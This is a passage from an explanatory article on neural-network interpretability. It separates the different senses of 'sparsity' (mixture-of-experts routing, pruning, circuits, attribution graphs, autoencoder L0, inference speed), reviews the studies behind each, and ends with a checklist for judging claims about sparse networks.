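where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ is its routing weight, which is zero for every expert the router didn't pick. These models are often called sparse, which suggests that few of their weights are nonzero. But the zeros are in $g$, which changes from token to token. OLMoE-1B-7B, for example, has about 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion on each token. The other 6 billion aren't zero, and the next token may need them. A neuron in a chosen expert also normally reads from every channel of the residual stream. To tell this apart from weight sparsity, ask whether the unused weights are the same on every input.

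Terminology in the research literature adds to the confusion. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, call the ratio $N_A/N$ "network sparsity". They also call a feature monosemantic if it overlaps little with other features, even if it doesn't line up with a neuron.

To study superposition, they trained toy models to store 100 features in 20 channels, which either belonged to one dense model or were divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense model packed the most features into each channel, and models with more experts packed fewer. Features in different experts can't interfere with each other. For example, if one expert holds features 1 to 3 in two channels and another holds features 4 to 6 in two more, features 1 and 4 never overlap. But if both features are present and the router picks only one expert, the output has to leave one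 out. They suggest in the abstract that these models could be more interpretable "without sacrificing performance", but the dense model had a lower error at every level of feature sparsity. The gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked for the same effect in real language models. They trained classifiers to detect 58 concepts from a few neurons at a time. Single-neuron classifiers did better in mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones, and the advantage was larger when the router used a smaller share of the experts. OLMoE also beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters per token.

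However, the comparison favours the experts in two ways. Herbst and colleagues took the best expert in any layer, which gave these models many more candidates. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. Their score, F1, combines the share of positive examples that a classifier finds with the share of its positive labels that are correct. If 90% of the tokens reaching an expert contain the concept, a classifier that labels every token positive has an F1 of about 0.95. Some of the experts' advantage may therefore come from the router rather than from clearer neurons.

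Routing may still help people interpret a model. Gao and colleagues suggest that a model that doesn't use every parameter on every token could have more nonzero weights without computing in superposition. They are interested in combining routing with weight sparsity in mixture-of-experts models where each expert would have few connections.

### Networks pruned for efficiency

A pruned network has weights set to zero, but this does not necessarily make it easier to understand. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) tested the hypothesis that unnecessary weights hide a simpler function, using the image classifier ResNet-50. They repeatedly removed the 20% of remaining weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained the network again.

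They then counted the units that recognise a concept people can name. A unit qualified if the image regions where it responded strongly overlapped enough with regions that people had labelled, for instance as a colour or an object. After eight rounds of pruning, with 16.8% of the weights left, both the accuracy and the number of interpretable units were about the same as before. Further pruning reduced both. Removing unneeded weights therefore did not make more units interpretable. The test measures what units respond to and doesn't count connections, so pruning could still make circuits easier to trace. Zhang's pruned classifiers are better evidence on that question, and their circuits had at least as many nodes as those of the dense original.

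Pruning for efficiency also usually leaves a neuron with far too many connections for a reader to list. A neuron with 4,096 incoming and outgoing weights keeps 2,048 at 50% pruning, a common level in studies of language models, and about 688 at the level where ResNet-50 began to perform worse. It keeps about 4 if 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, as in the sparsest transformers of Gao and colleagues. Those transformers were also trained under that limit, while efficiency pruning usually starts from a network that has learned to use all its weights.

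Researchers still use sparse autoencoders to interpret pruned language models. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights in the attention and MLP layers of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. In one layer of Gemma, an autoencoder trained on the original model explained 86.7% of the variance in the pruned model's residual stream, compared with 88.3% for one trained on the pruned model. For MLP outputs, the figures were 63.1% and 75.0%. An existing autoencoder can therefore remain useful after pruning, without training a new one. This is evidence that pruning preserves much of what the autoencoder had found, but it doesn't show that pruning makes the model's own units any clearer.

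How well the old dictionary works depends on which weights are removed. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, measure the disturbance as

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W\, x\|^2,$$

where $\Delta W$ is the change in the weights and $x$ is the layer's input. Suppose a unit has weights of 1 and 0.5, and the average squares of its two inputs are 0.01 and 4. Magnitude pruning deletes the smaller weight, which gives $\varepsilon^2 = 0.25 \times 4 = 1$. Wanda, a method that multiplies each weight by the typical size of its input, deletes the larger one, which gives only $1 \times 0.01 = 0.01$.

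Pruning can damage the features an autoencoder finds even when its reconstructions still preserve the model's predictions. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, magnitude pruning at 50% lowered the variance explained by existing autoencoders from 88% to 78%, and Wanda lowered it to 85%. Magnitude pruning also cut the Spurious Correlation Removal score by 57% and the Targeted Probe Perturbation score by 79%, while a measure of how well the reconstructions preserve the model's predictions fell only from 0.99 to 0.96. Chanin found the Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation scores unreliable, so the fall in explained variance is safer evidence of the damage.

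Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, instead trained new autoencoders on pruned models and looked for the original models' features in them. Rare features survived much better than common ones. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of the weights in Gemma 3 1B, 76% of the rarest fifth of features had a close match in the new autoencoder, compared with 15% of the most common fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning destroys generic features and spares specialised ones.

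A high feature survival rate after pruning is weak evidence that pruning has kept the parts of a model that matter. Autoencoders trained on the original model and a lightly pruned one shared 50% to 80% of their features, while those trained on the same model from different random seeds shared fewer than 4%. The comparison between models used the same seed, so both autoencoders probably started with the same random directions, which may explain the overlap. With TopK, latents are trained only on inputs where they are active, so rare features may match partly because they have moved less from their shared starting point. Features that survived were also no more important than those that didn't, since removing either kind changed the model's output by almost the same amount.

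### Small circuits cut from dense models

Researchers also prune networks to isolate a single behaviour, and the small circuit that remains can make the whole model look sparse. Arora and colleagues' *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* shows that about 200 neurons account for how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. The title describes circuits, not the whole model, and almost every weight in Llama is nonzero.

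A model can have small circuits even if it uses all of its neurons. Llama has 458,752 neurons at each token position. If every task used its own set of 200, about 2,300 tasks would use them all. In practice, tasks share neurons, so a neuron with a clear role in one circuit may do something else in another. The zeros outside the circuit come from the analysis, in which the researchers chose one task and held the other neurons at their average values.

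Comparing circuits from different models can show more than examining a single circuit. Gao and colleagues used the same pruning search on dense and weight-sparse models, so if the circuits are equally faithful to both models, pruning alone can't explain the 16-fold difference in the number of edges.

Choosing what to delete can also add structure. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) examined pruned networks whose remaining weights had been reset to their initial values, and found that some neurons seemed to recognise simple concepts, such as colours, before any retraining. One explanation is that "masking is learning": the pattern of deleted weights stores some of what the network learned before pruning. If so, a search that deletes nodes to improve performance on a task could create part of the behaviour it finds, as happened in Drori's test with the made-up grammar rule. One safeguard, used with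 the bracket circuit, is to test predictions drawn from the circuit on the complete model.

### Edges missing from one prompt's graph

A missing edge in an attribution graph is poor evidence that two features are unconnected. The source feature may be inactive on that prompt, or the connection may fall below the cutoff for drawing it.

Looking at more prompts helps less than one might expect. Suppose a feature is active on 1 in 10,000 tokens and someone studies 1,000 graphs for prompts of 20 tokens each. If activations are independent, the chance that the feature never appears is

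$$(1 - 0.0001)^{20{,}000} \approx 0.135.$$

So about one in seven such features would be missing from every graph, along with all their connections. An edge is even easier to miss, because both of its features must be active. If someone claims that a model doesn't use a feature for some purpose, it helps to know whether they activated the feature and checked, or whether it was inactive on their prompts.

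A zero in a stored weight matrix is stronger evidence than a zero activation, because it rules out a direct connection between two units on every input. The units may still be connected indirectly.

### Two counts called L0

An autoencoder with an $L_0$ of 64 has 64 active latents per token, while a transformer with an $L_0$ of 10 million has 10 million nonzero weights in total. Neither figure can be converted into the other, so it is a mistake to call the autoencoder sparser because 64 is smaller.

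"Sparsity" can refer to either the weights or the activations of the same autoencoder. Gupte and colleagues (2025) prune the weights of existing sparse autoencoders and call the results "sparse SAEs". In their paper, a sparsity of 25% means that a quarter of the autoencoder's weights are zero, but "$L_0$ sparsity" means the average number of active latents per token.

The two counts don't even have to move together. Borobia and colleagues pruned Gemma 2 2B in two ways and ran an existing autoencoder on the results:

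| Pruning method | Weights removed | Active latents per token | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 89.4 | 26.7% |
| Magnitude | 50% | 57.9 | 53.3% |
| Wanda | 50% | 111.9 | 37.3% |

The two pruned models have the same share of weights removed, but one activates fewer latents than the original and the other activates more. The lower count isn't evidence of a simpler model, because that model's autoencoder fails to explain over half of the variance.

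Converting the counts to percentages doesn't solve the problem. When Borobia and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, they allowed 64 active latents per token for every model. That is 0.69% of the 9,216 latents for Gemma 3 1B, but 0.35% of the 18,432 for Gemma 2 2B. The Gemma 2 2B autoencoder looks twice as sparse, even though a reader has 64 latents to explain on each token in both cases.

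Sparsity scales can also run in opposite directions. In pruning research, a sparsity of 0.06 usually means that 6% of the weights are zero, so the network is nearly dense. Herbst and colleagues define routing sparsity as the share of experts in use, so 0.06 means that about 94% of the experts are idle. A reader therefore needs to know whether a figure refers to the zeros or the nonzeros.

### Faster inference

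Both kinds of sparsity can save arithmetic, because a multiplication is unnecessary if either the weight or the activation is zero. Hunter, Spracklen and Ahmad (2021), in *Two Sparsities Are Better Than One*, point out that the savings multiply. If 10% of weights and 10% of activations are nonzero, and their positions are independent, the share of products left is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01.$$

If a unit has 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are connected and 100 are active, then on average 10 products are nonzero. The actual number can range from 0 to 100, depending on how many of the connected inputs are active.

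The number of remaining products doesn't indicate whether a unit has a meaning. Suppose the unit detects French text, and someone reconnects its 100 weights to randomly chosen inputs. On average, 10 products still remain, so the unit takes as much arithmetic as before, but it no longer detects French. A unit connected at random from the start would take equally little arithmetic, and it would have no function to explain.

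Speed is also a poor measure of the number of zeros. Hunter and colleagues used an ordinary processor to multiply matrices that were 96% zeros. In theory, skipping the zeros in one matrix makes multiplication 25 times as fast, and skipping them in both makes it 625 times as fast. With zeros in arbitrary positions, they measured a speedup of about 2 from skipping zeros in one matrix and no speedup from skipping them in both. Arranging the nonzero entries in blocks raised the speedup from skipping zeros in both to almost 6.

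Placing the nonzero weights to suit the hardware produced much larger gains. The method overlays several sparse matrices whose nonzero entries never fall in the same position, so that together they form one dense matrix the chip can process efficiently. On a reconfigurable chip, a network with both kinds of sparsity ran up to 110 times as fast as an optimised dense version. The experiments measured speed and energy use, so they are good evidence about efficiency, but they did not test whether anyone could explain the units.

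Sparsity can make a network easier to interpret without making it faster. In the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues, 1 in 1,000 weights and 1 in 4 activations are nonzero, so only about 1 in 4,000 products would remain if the positions were independent. Yet these models are far less efficient to run than dense ones of similar ability. Judging interpretability by speed would therefore rank them among the least interpretable models, even though they have some of the clearest known circuits. Claims that sparsity helps people understand a network should be tested by measuring understanding, for example by checking whether people can predict what the network will do on new inputs.

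### A checklist for claims about sparse networks

1. What is zero? It could be stored weights, activations, routing weights, derivatives, or connections that an analysis has left out. The claim should also give the number of nonzero entries and the total.
2. In which basis? A ReLU neuron's zero has a fixed meaning, but rotating the residual stream can fill in the zeros of the matrices that read from it. An autoencoder's zeros depend on its learned dictionary.
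3. For which inputs? A deleted weight is zero on all of them, while an idle expert or an inactive latent may be needed on the next token. A circuit is tied to the task and the prompts that produced it.
4. By whose choice? Zeros may emerge in ordinary training, or a designer may impose them through a limit such as $k$. A researcher may also add them afterwards by pruning or by setting a threshold.
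5. What was measured? Speed, prediction loss, reconstruction error, the ease of naming units and the size of circuits are separate results. Someone who claims that one of them implies another should provide evidence for the link.
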